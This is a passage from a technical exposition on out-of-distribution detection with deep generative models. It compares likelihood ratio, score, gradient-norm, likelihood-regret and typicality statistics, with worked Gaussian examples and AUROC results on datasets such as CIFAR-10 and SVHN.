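Suppose $D = 2$ and the three points are $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$, whose mean is $(1,1)$. Their squared lengths sum to 10 and their squared distances from the mean sum to 4, so the likelihood ratio statistic is 6. The squared distance from $\theta_0$ to $\hat\theta$ is 2, and multiplying it by the information, 3, gives a Wald statistic of 6. The gradient of the log-likelihood at $\theta_0$ is $(3,3)$, and dividing its squared length, 18, by 3 gives a score statistic of 6. The gradient statistic is the inner product of $(3,3)$ and $\hat\theta - \theta_0 = (1,1)$, which is also 6.

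Under the null, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is $e^{-S/2}$. The batch's p-value is $e^{-3} = 0.0498$, so a test at the 5% level narrowly rejects it. Tested separately, the three points have p-values of 0.61, 0.08 and 0.14, so the test rejects none of them. None of the points is far from the origin, but all three lie on the same side of it.

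For a single point, $n\|\bar{x}\|^2$ becomes $\|x\|^2$, and the log-likelihood of the point under the fitted model is

$$\log p_{\theta_0}(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}.$$

The statistic is therefore large exactly when the likelihood is low. In two dimensions, the rules "$\|x\|^2 > 5.99$" and "log-likelihood below −4.83" flag the same points. All four classical tests coincide with Bishop's rule here, so they never flag the origin, where the density is highest.

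The coincidence depends on the choice of family. Suppose the fitted model is again $N(0, I_D)$, but the family is $N(0, \sigma^2 I_D)$, so that the spread can vary and the mean cannot. The score statistic of one point is then

$$S_S = \frac{(\|x\|^2 - D)^2}{2D},$$

which is large for vectors that are too short as well as for vectors that are too long. With $D = 100$, the origin scores 50, far above the threshold of about 4. So two analysts with identical fitted densities can get opposite verdicts on the same point, because they allowed different parameters to vary.

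### Refitting the model to the test batch

The likelihood ratio, Wald and gradient statistics all contain $\hat\theta$, so each new batch requires a new fit. Fitting a normal mean only requires computing an average, but fitting a deep generative model means retraining the network on the test batch, or on one image in the single-point case. The score statistic requires no refitting because it uses only a gradient and an information matrix at $\theta_0$.

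Refitting takes a lot of compute and, worse, the best fit to a single point may not exist. In the family $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ with both parameters free, setting $\mu = x$ and shrinking $\sigma$ raises the density at $x$ without limit. The density is about 400 at $\sigma = 0.001$ and 400,000 at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$. The likelihood ratio statistic is therefore infinite for every $x$, whether or not $x$ is in-distribution.

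A second, different point in the batch prevents this collapse for a single normal distribution, but not for a mixture. One component can shrink onto one point while another spreads over the other points and keeps their likelihoods above zero, so the total log-likelihood goes to infinity however large the batch is.

Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that deep models have the same defect. They studied models in which a network maps a hidden variable $z$ to the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, as the decoder does in many VAEs. In their construction, a decoder with a single hidden unit places the mean at one data point for every $z$. For half of the values of $z$, the variance stays near 1, so every other data point keeps a positive density. For the other half, the variance shrinks to zero, so the density at the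 chosen point goes to infinity. The resulting model is useless because it describes only a symmetric distribution around one observation.

The likelihood stays bounded if the variances have a positive lower limit, or if the model assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, which can't exceed 1. But a bound alone doesn't make the statistic informative. Suppose the family is so flexible that refitting it to any single point reaches the same maximum log-likelihood, $c$. Then

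$$S_{LR} = 2\,(c - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)),$$

and ranking points by $S_{LR}$ is the same as ranking them by low likelihood. The normal family with unknown mean is an example, with $c = -\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$. With discrete pixels, a network that could memorize any image completely would have $c = 0$. Either way, the single-point likelihood ratio inherits the failure on house numbers.

One compromise is to stop the refit early. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate $\hat\theta$ for the Wald and gradient statistics with a few optimization steps starting from $\theta_0$. They report, without giving numbers, that the updates were very unstable and caused computational problems, and they continued with the score statistic alone. A single step of ordinary gradient ascent moves the parameters by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient statistic is then $\eta\|g\|^2$, which depends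 only on the length of the gradient at $\theta_0$, so no refit is needed. If the step is $I(\theta_0)^{-1}g$ instead, the gradient statistic equals the score statistic.

Another way to restrain the refit is to keep the clean data in it. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, consider how much the parameters would improve if the test point were added to the training set of $N$ clean points. The added point shifts the optimum by only about $1/N$ times the inverse single-point Fisher information times the gradient of that point. Substituting this shift into a second-order expansion gives the score statistic again, up to a constant factor, without any refitting. The expansion covers only small moves away from $\theta_0$, so it excludes the possibility, still present in principle, that a mixture component collapses onto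 the added point.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, did refit a deep model to each test image, but only part of it. They worked with VAEs, whose networks for $p(x \mid z)$ and $q(z \mid x)$ are called the decoder and the encoder. For each image they proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and train the encoder further on this one image, so as to raise the lower bound on its log-likelihood.
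3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the new encoder, and subtract the first estimate from the second.

This difference is called the *likelihood regret*, and a large value counts as evidence that the image is OOD. Like a likelihood ratio statistic, it is the height after refitting minus the height before, but it omits the factor of 2 and most of the parameters are frozen during refitting.

Freezing the decoder also changes what the statistic measures. The density $p_{\theta_0}(x)$ depends only on the decoder and the distribution of $z$, so retraining the encoder changes the lower bound but not the true likelihood of the image. The bound is below the log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder's proposal and the true distribution of $z$ given $x$, and the regret is the part of this gap that retraining removes. Likelihood regret therefore tests whether the trained encoder handles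 an image as well as it could, and tests $\tilde\theta = \theta_0$ only indirectly. The idea is still reasonable, because the encoder learned its proposals from clean images.

The results depend on the restriction. The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a set of scene photographs, "constant" images have a single colour, and "noise" images have random pixels.

| OOD images | Encoder refitted | Whole VAE refitted | Low likelihood |
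|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.875 | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| LSUN | 0.691 | 0.468 | 0.494 |
| CelebA | 0.714 | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| Constant | 0.974 | 0.322 | 0.258 |
| Noise | 0.994 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

Refitting the encoder alone reverses the failure on house numbers. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder too, the advantage disappeared, which they attribute to overfitting, since the full model can adapt to any image, OOD or not. The first four rows of the column for the full refit are close to those for plain likelihood, as the formula $2(c - \log p_{\theta_0}(x))$ predicts for a family that can fit anything. Noise is the exception, plausibly because a short refit can't memorize random pixels, so their likelihood hardly rises and their regret is small.

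Likelihood regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image in these experiments. Its main limitation is that it relies on the narrow hidden layer of a VAE to prevent overfitting. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models have no separate encoder to refit.

### Ratios against a fixed alternative

Several other OOD scores also go by the name of likelihood ratio, and Bhumika K and colleagues group them with likelihood regret as corrections to the likelihood. They compare the fitted model with a second distribution $q$ chosen in advance:

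$$R(x) = \log q(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

This test needs no refit, so the degeneracy cannot arise. But the alternative is a single distribution instead of a family, which can change the power drastically. For the instrument with null $N(0,1)$, suppose the analyst chooses $N(2,1)$ as the alternative. Then $R(x) = 2x - 2$, and a test at the 5% level rejects readings above 1.645. If the instrument has drifted to 2, this test detects the drift with probability 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the classical test, which rejects when $|x| > 1.96$. If the instrument has drifted to $-2$, the classical test still has power 0.52, but the test against $N(2,1)$ rejects only about one reading in 7,500.

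The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that the likelihood ratio test has the highest power if $q$ is the true OOD distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) relies on this result and estimates the ratio for each pixel's features. The true OOD distribution is unknown, so the method substitutes a collection of outliers, and the guarantee covers only OOD data that resemble those outliers.

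Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose $q$ to cancel whatever misleads the likelihood. They noticed that the likelihood of an image under a model of clothing pictures depended heavily on the number of black background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. They therefore assumed that an input consists of an independent background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, so that

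$$R(x) = [\log q(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)] + [\log q(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)].$$

If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the first bracket is near zero and only the meaningful part affects the ratio. To obtain such a $q$, they trained a second network of the same design on clean data after replacing a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The replacement destroys shapes but preserves general statistics.

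With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem, in which short DNA fragments from bacterial classes discovered before 2011 were the clean data and fragments from classes discovered after 2016 were OOD. There the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755.

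Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used an ordinary image compressor as the second model. A lossless compressor gives short files to simple images and long files to complex ones. A file of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so the ratio in bits is

$$R(x) = -\log_2 p_{\theta_0}(x) - L(x).$$

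A positive value means that the compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the model trained on clean data does. The correction addresses the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size across many data sets, which was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. With Glow, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10. These figures are somewhat inflated because the clean images in the comparison were Glow's training images. Held-out CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images, whereas a score that responds only to OOD data would give 0.5.

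Neither $q$ describes a plausible source of OOD images. A house number is neither a CIFAR-10 photograph with some pixels replaced nor a random draw from a compressor's implied distribution. The ratios work when subtracting $\log q$ removes more of the misleading variation than of the useful variation, and the lemma doesn't guarantee this. According to *Resultant* (2024), the ratio widens the gap between the average scores of OOD and clean data only if the background model assigns OOD data the higher average log-likelihood. An analyst can't check this condition without OOD examples. Ren and colleagues used a different OOD set to help choose the amount of noise, though they found that simulated OOD data could also work. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the problem as only partly solved, because the user still has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

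Changing only the main model can break the correction. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.265 for SVHN from the background ratio. The compressor ratio, using PNG, scored 0.912 on SVHN but 0.032 on random noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. Noise hardly compresses, so $L(x)$ is very large, and the VAE's likelihood does not fall far enough to compensate.

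Choi and colleagues found that the brightness of the OOD images can decide whether detection succeeds. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CelebA faces that they had made darker or brighter. With a background model trained on randomly perturbed images, the AUROC rose from 0.010 for the darkest faces to 0.870 for the brightest. With a background model trained on blurred images, it fell from 0.941 to 0.004 over the same range. Their own method, which is derived from the score statistic and uses no second model, had an AUROC between 0.774 and 0.976 throughout.

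## Computing the score statistic for a deep network

The score statistic needs no refit, so the main computation per test point is one gradient of the log-likelihood at $\theta_0$. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one forward and one backward pass. On the same VAE and graphics card, Choi and colleagues processed about 110 images per second with a score-type statistic and about 2.5 per second with likelihood regret.

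The gradient also removes a weakness of the likelihood. If an invertible map $T$ re-expresses a point $x$ in new coordinates, then

$$\log p^{\text{new}}_\theta(T(x)) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* and measure how much the likelihood itself can change. For twenty CIFAR-10 images, switching from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates changed the log-likelihood by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. That spread is larger than the gap of 1.075 bits between photographs and house numbers in the 2018 experiment with Glow.

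### Size and singularity of the Fisher information

The other term, the inverse of $I(\theta_0)$, is difficult to compute. A network with $P$ parameters has a Fisher information matrix with $P^2$ entries. The Glow model of Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters, so storing its matrix would take about 7,700 terabytes, and the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of $P$.

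Even with unlimited memory, the inverse might not exist. Many networks contain units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The log-likelihood of every possible point is therefore flat in that direction, and the Fisher information has an eigenvalue of zero. (Swapping hidden units gives only isolated duplicates, which do not by themselves make the matrix singular.)

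A small example is the family $N(ab, 1)$ with parameters $a$ and $b$, fitted at $a = b = 1$. The gradient at a reading $x$ is $(x-1)(1,1)$, and the Fisher information is

$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant zero. The data can determine the product $ab$ but not the two factors.

Estimating the matrix from data is another reason it is singular. An average of $T$ outer products has rank at most $T$, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images for the model's 44 million parameters.

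### The diagonal approximation

Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which has one entry per weight. For a single test point, the computation goes as follows:

1. For each of $T$ clean training points $x_t$, compute the gradient $\nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(x_t)$ and square every entry.
2. Average the squares over the training points. The result, $D$, holds the typical squared gradient of each weight.
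3. Compute $(D + \varepsilon)^{\xi}$ entry by entry, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\xi = 1$.
4. Compute the gradient $g$ of the test point, square its entries, divide them by the values from step 3 and add up:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{g_j^2}{(D_j + \varepsilon)^{\xi}} .$$

For a batch, $g$ is the sum of the gradients of its $n$ points, and the denominator gains a factor of $n$. Step 1 requires squaring each point's gradient before summing, but deep learning software normally adds up the gradients of a whole minibatch first. For example, if two gradients are 3 and −3, the sum of their squares is 18, but the square of their sum is 0. Bergamin and colleagues looped over the images one at a time, though faster tools exist.

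The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a weight never receives a gradient from clean data. If an OOD image then gives that weight a gradient of only 0.01, the weight adds 10,000 to the statistic. Dauncey and colleagues object that a fixed $\varepsilon$ can also erase information. Whole layers can have gradients that are typically around $10^{-6}$. A weight in such a layer has $D_j = 10^{-12}$, so $\varepsilon$ dominates its denominator. For a clean point, it adds about 0.0001 to the statistic, whereas a weight with larger gradients would add about 1.

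An exponent $\xi$ below 1 dampens extreme values of $D$. With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, lowering $\xi$ from 1 to 0.75 reduced the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.688. As $\xi$ approaches 0, every denominator approaches 1, so the statistic approaches the squared length of the gradient.

The Fisher information is defined as an average over samples from the model, but step 2 averages over training data. Bergamin and colleagues chose training data because a PixelCNN++ generates images pixel by pixel, which makes drawing many samples slow. If the model matches the clean distribution, both averages estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, $S$ would differ from Rao's statistic even if the off-diagonal entries were kept.

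With $\xi = 1$ and negligible $\varepsilon$, the average of $S$ over the training points equals $P$, because each weight contributes an average of 1. So clean points do not have scores near zero, even though their gradients cancel when summed. An OOD point stands out only if its gradient is larger than those of clean points, measured in the directions and units that $D$ defines.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix makes it invertible but can distort the statistic. For the family $N(ab,1)$ at $a = b = 1$, the diagonal is $(1,1)$, so $S = 2(x-1)^2$. The correct value is $(x-1)^2$, because the distribution depends only on the product $ab$. The ranking of points is unchanged, but the standard 5% threshold for two parameters, 5.99, would reject about 8% of in-distribution points.

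### The plain gradient norm

Replacing the Fisher information with the identity matrix takes the least computation and leaves the gradient norm $\|g\|$, but it discards the scaling. Suppose a model's two parameters are the means of two sensors that both read zero on average, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. The gradient for each mean is the reading divided by that sensor's variance, and the Fisher information is exactly diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01.

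| Readings | Standard deviations from zero | Gradient | Squared norm | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 10) | 1.2 and 1 | (12, 0.1) | 144.01 | 2.44 |
| (0.03, 80) | 0.3 and 8 | (3, 0.8) | 9.64 | 64.09 |

The first pair of readings is ordinary, and the second contains an error of eight standard deviations. Ranking by gradient norm still makes the first pair look more suspicious, because the precise sensor routinely produces large gradients.

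In 2022, Bergamin and colleagues compared both versions on deep models. The table gives AUROCs for single images. Adam and RMSProp are training algorithms. The hierarchical VAE has three layers of hidden variables.

| Model | SVHN clean, CIFAR-10 OOD: norm | Same pair: diagonal score | CIFAR-10 clean, SVHN OOD: norm | Same pair: diagonal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.267 | 0.954 | 0.792 | 0.707 |
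| Glow (Adam) | 0.566 | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.918 | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.794 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.101 | 0.986 | 0.807 | 0.734 |

The plain norm fails badly when house numbers are the clean data, and using the diagonal greatly improves it. When CIFAR-10 is the clean data, the plain norm does better in every row. At least for PixelCNN++ and the VAE, both results occur because house numbers tend to have larger gradient norms whichever dataset the model was trained on. For PixelCNN++, the house number has the larger norm in 73% of pairs under the SVHN model and in 79% under the CIFAR-10 model. The norm's good results on CIFAR-10 therefore depend partly on which OOD images the benchmark contains, as do the likelihood's good results on SVHN.

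With the diagonal score, two checkpoints from the same Glow training run had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.689 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, even though their likelihoods on test data were practically the same. Bergamin and colleagues also noticed that the statistic did somewhat worse for the larger models used on natural images, and they suspect that the diagonal approximation is the cause.

Using a simpler model does not solve the problem. When Bergamin and colleagues fitted mixtures of normal distributions to CIFAR-10, the score statistic had an AUROC against SVHN of 0.351 with 50 components and 0.329 with 100, so house numbers usually looked *less* anomalous than CIFAR-10 photographs. The same kind of mixture fitted to clothing images separated them from digits with an AUROC of about 0.88. Bergamin and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to how poorly such a mixture describes natural photographs.

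### Correlated weights and separate layers

Choi and colleagues went beyond the diagonal by treating each layer as a block and approximating the correlations within it. In a fully connected layer with input $h$ and weights $W$, let $\delta$ be the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output before any nonlinearity. The gradient for the weights is the product $h\delta^T$, and the layer's block of the Fisher information is approximately

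$$\mathbb{E}[hh^T] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^T],$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This would be exact if $h$ and $\delta$ were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, but the two factors have only $10^6$ each.

Choi and colleagues use a version of this method called EKFAC, which rotates the gradient onto the eigenvectors of the two factors, where its entries should be nearly uncorrelated. It then measures the average squared gradient along each eigenvector and divides by it, as in the diagonal approximation. Each layer yields one score. Because these scores have different scales, Choi and colleagues subtract each layer's mean on clean data, divide by its standard deviation, and take the largest result, or zero if every result is negative.

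On a VAE trained on clothing images, replacing the diagonal approximation with EKFAC raised the AUROC against a mixture of OOD datasets from 0.980 to 0.998. The gain was largest for random noise, from 0.885 to 0.992. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.907 against SVHN but only 0.526 against the scene photographs of LSUN. These scores use only the encoder's weights, so, like likelihood regret, they give little direct information about the density.

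For Glow, Choi and colleagues used the faster diagonal version and only one type of layer, the invertible 1 × 1 convolutions. The AUROC was 0.940 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.562 for clothing against digits. Including the other convolutional layers raised the AUROC for clothing against digits to 0.733 but lowered the AUROC against the mixture of OOD datasets from 0.885 to 0.857, so an analyst with only clean data would not know which layers to choose.

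Dauncey and colleagues use every layer but approximate each block more crudely, by a multiple of the identity. They justify this by estimating small pieces of the matrix from 1,024 model samples. After rescaling, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. This gives the approximation only limited support, because in a block of 50 weights, the 49 off-diagonal entries in a row could together be almost ten times as large as the diagonal entry.

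Their more persuasive observation is that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate the norm of the whole gradient. They therefore compute the squared norm $f_j$ for each layer $j$ and record the mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ of $\log f_j$ on held-out clean data. Under the approximation, $f_j$ is proportional to a chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom, whose logarithm is close to normal. The OOD score is the negative logarithm of the joint normal density, treating layers as independent. Up to a constant, it equals

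$$\sum_j \frac{(\log f_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} .$$

Rescaling all the weights of a layer adds the same constant to $\log f_j$ and $\mu_j$, so the score does not change. Unlike the score statistic, this score also rises when a layer's gradient is unusually small. Adjacent layers have correlated gradient norms, but the correlation fades quickly with distance.

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on five image datasets and tested each against the other four. The table shows single-image AUROCs averaged over the twenty pairs, with the 2019 typicality statistic for comparison.

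| Model | Layer-wise gradients | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, 1,353 layers | 0.852 | 0.726 |
| Diffusion model, 276 layers | 0.726 | 0.704 |

With Glow, the layer-wise score performed best on 17 of the 20 pairs. It still failed on some, with an AUROC of 0.300 for a model fitted to ImageNet images and tested on celebrity faces. Batches helped in other cases. For CIFAR-10 against faces, the AUROC rose from 0.516 with single images to 0.953 with batches of five.

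The diffusion model's advantage is slight. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its layer-wise score reached an AUROC of only 0.557, compared with 0.901 for typicality. Computing this model's full bound on the likelihood takes about a minute per image, so Dauncey and colleagues differentiated only the term for the last denoising step. Their VAE, which generated incoherent images, gave AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67 for single images. These results, like those for the mixtures fitted to CIFAR-10, suggest that no approximation of the Fisher information can make up for a poor model.

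Dauncey and colleagues did not test their method against the other two and do not claim that it is better. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also uses layer-wise gradient norms and the identity approximation.

### The Fisher kernel and the Mahalanobis distance

The score statistic also has a two-sample interpretation. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two samples by mapping every point to a vector of features and measuring the distance between the two average vectors. Bergamin and colleagues take the features from the fitted model:

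$$\Phi(x) = I_1^{-1/2}\, \nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $I_1$ is the Fisher information for one point. The corresponding similarity measure between points, the inner product of their features, is the *Fisher kernel*. At the maximum of the likelihood, the clean training gradients average to zero, so the distance depends only on the test batch:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Phi(\tilde{x}_i) \Big\|^2 = \frac{S_S}{n}.$$

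The score statistic is therefore $n$ times a squared distance between the test batch and the clean data, and it makes sense as a test of the data null even without the parametric assumptions. With the diagonal approximation, the two versions had almost identical AUROCs, such as 0.7070 and 0.7067 for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Bergamin and colleagues prefer the score statistic because it does not require the average training gradient.

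With the identity matrix, subtracting the average training gradient can change the result. For the hierarchical VAE trained on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.451 with the subtraction and 0.101 without it. The theory assumes that training ends at a maximum of the likelihood, where the average gradient is zero and subtracting it changes nothing, so training had evidently not reached a maximum here.

The same framework includes a popular detector for classifiers. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a feature vector $z$ from a mean $\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma$, is the square root of $(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$. It measures distance in standard deviations while allowing for correlations. For the family $N(\mu, \Sigma)$ with known $\Sigma$, the gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ and the Fisher information is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so

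$$S_S = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1}\, \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The single-point score statistic is exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance, as with the values 2.44 and 64.09 for the two sensors. The Mahalanobis detector for classifiers fits a normal distribution to the network's internal features for each class, with a shared covariance, and uses the distance to the nearest class mean. Bergamin and colleagues show that this detector's score approximates the Fisher-kernel statistic if the classes are equally common and well separated and only the class means are treated as parameters.

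### Gradients with respect to the data

*Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (Eguchi, 2026) distinguishes two gradients that are both called the "score". The Fisher score, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$, has one entry per parameter and describes how to change the model to make $x$ more likely. The Stein score, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$, has one entry per pixel and describes how to change the image to make it more likely under the model. Diffusion models learn the Stein score for images with various amounts of added noise.

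The gradients with respect to the parameters and the data are easy to confuse because they differ only in sign for the family $N(\theta, I)$. In general they differ by more than that. For $N(0,\sigma^2)$ at $\sigma = 1$, the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is $x^2 - 1$, which is zero at $x = \pm 1$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is $-x$, which is zero at $x = 0$. The data gradient also depends on the choice of data coordinates, because the volume term that vanished above depends on $x$.

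Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, build a detector on the data-space gradient. With $s(x) = -\nabla_x \log p(x)$, their statistic is

$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_x s(x))} .$$

The denominator measures the curvature of the log-density. For points drawn from $p$, the numerator and denominator have the same expected value, so $T$ should be near 1 in high dimensions. For $N(0, I_d)$, $T$ equals $\|x\|^2/d$, which is the score statistic for the mean divided by $d$. Barkley and colleagues estimate the density of $T$ on clean data and flag points where this density is low, whereas the score test rejects only large values. Their rule would therefore flag the origin, where $T = 0$, although its score statistic is as small as possible.

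SCOPED needs no gradient with respect to the weights. It estimates the trace with a random probe vector, which takes about as much compute as one more pass through the network. It does this calculation at two noise levels and keeps the result that more strongly indicates an outlier. In the image experiments, the diffusion model was always trained on CelebA, whatever the clean data were. The clean data were used only to choose the noise levels and estimate the density of $T$, so SCOPED does not test whether a point came from a model fitted to the clean data.

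Over nine pairs of datasets, SCOPED had an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.652 for a diffusion model's likelihood, which takes 1,000 passes per image to compute. It scored 0.814 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.477, slightly worse than chance, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs. Using OOD images to choose the best noise level for that last pair would have raised its AUROC to 0.768. Jaziri and colleagues instead keep several statistics from a range of noise levels, because each level retains different information about the image.

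## The typicality statistic and the meaning of one-sided

In the score test, only large values of the statistic are evidence against the null. Bergamin and colleagues call such a statistic *one-sided*, meaning that it tends to be larger for OOD data. The word has two other meanings in this field, and a test can be one-sided in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of one-sided

In statistics textbooks, a test is usually one-sided if its alternative restricts a parameter to one direction. If the instrument from the first section can only drift upwards, the alternative is $\mu > 0$, and the best test at the 5% level rejects readings above 1.645. The alternative $\mu \neq 0$ is two-sided.

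In OOD detection, "one-sided" often describes Bishop's rule, which puts a threshold on the lower tail of the log-likelihood and ignores the upper tail.

The test $|x| > 1.96$ rejects only for large values of $|x|$ and flags only readings with low likelihood, so it is one-sided in two of these senses, although its alternative covers drift in both directions. The test $x > 1.645$ has a one-sided alternative but isn't a threshold on the likelihood, because it flags a reading of 2 and passes a reading of −2, which has the same density.

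From here on, "one-sided" has the meaning Bergamin and colleagues give it. The log-likelihood is not one-sided in this sense, because a model fitted to CIFAR-10 assigns unusually high likelihoods to images of house numbers and unusually low ones to noisy photographs. Taking an absolute value gives a one-sided statistic. Let $L = -\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$ and let $c$ be a typical value of $L$. Then $|L - c|$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $L$ is below $c - t$ or above $c + t$, so one threshold on $|L - c|$ covers both tails of the likelihood. The typicality statistic has this form, with the model's entropy as $c$.

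### From typical sets to a statistic

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%. So 100 heads would be surprising, even though it is the most probable sequence.

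Information theory makes this precise with the *entropy*, the average negative log-likelihood of data from the model itself:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log p(x)] .$$

For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the *typical set* contains every sequence of $N$ independent points whose average negative log-likelihood is within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy:

$$H - \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p(x_i) \;\le\; H + \varepsilon .$$

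For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 per toss. A sequence with ten tails has an average of exactly 0.325, so it is typical for every $\varepsilon$, while the sequence of 100 heads has an average of 0.105. By the law of large numbers, the average for a sequence drawn from $p$ approaches $H$ as $N$ grows, so the typical set eventually contains nearly all the probability.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test by treating the test batch as the sequence. The batch belongs to the typical set if

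$$T = \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n -\log p_{\theta_0}(\tilde{x}_i) - H \right|$$

is at most $\varepsilon$. $T$ is the typicality statistic, and $\varepsilon$ becomes the rejection threshold. The law of large numbers says little about a batch of one image, but a similar argument can apply within the image. If the density is a product over dimensions, the log-likelihood is a sum of thousands of terms, and the dimensions play the role of the $N$ points.

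Like the likelihood, typicality depends on the coordinates. For a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1, every point has $T = 0$. For the square of that variable, $T$ is 0.31 at 0.25 and 1.30 at 0.01. A linear change of coordinates leaves $T$ unchanged because it shifts the entropy and every negative log-likelihood by the same amount.

### The Gaussian shell and the point at the origin

For $N(0, I_D)$, the negative log-likelihood of a point is $\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, and the entropy is $\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{D}{2}$. The first terms cancel, so for a single point

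$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\|x\|^2 - D\,\big| .$$

The typicality statistic is zero on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{D}$ and grows in both directions away from it. Nearly all points from the model lie close to this sphere, because their squared length is a sum of $D$ terms with mean 1 and variance 2, which has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. The length has a standard deviation of about 0.7 in any high dimension. With $D = 3{,}072$, the radius is 55.4, and 95% of points have lengths between 54.0 and 56.8.

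The density is nevertheless highest at the origin. It falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as $r^{D-1}$, and their product peaks near $\sqrt{D}$. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that deep models behave similarly. Of all the inputs they tried on a model of clothing images, an all-black image had the highest density, yet they never saw the model generate one. Researchers dispute whether this behavior explains the high likelihoods of house-number images, but the statistic can be useful either way.

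If the test point is the origin, its score statistic in the family $N(\theta, I_D)$ is $\|x\|^2 = 0$, the smallest possible value, so the p-value is 1. Its typicality statistic is $D/2$. For $D = 100$ this is 50, whereas the 5% threshold is about 14, and the p-value is about $10^{-8}$. Both tests use the correct model and have the correct level, but only the typicality test rejects the origin.

They disagree because the score test for the mean looks for a shift, while typicality, like the earlier score test for $\sigma$, looks for a change in spread. Typicality is a score test for other fitted models too. Raise the fitted density to a power $\beta$ and rescale it to integrate to 1:

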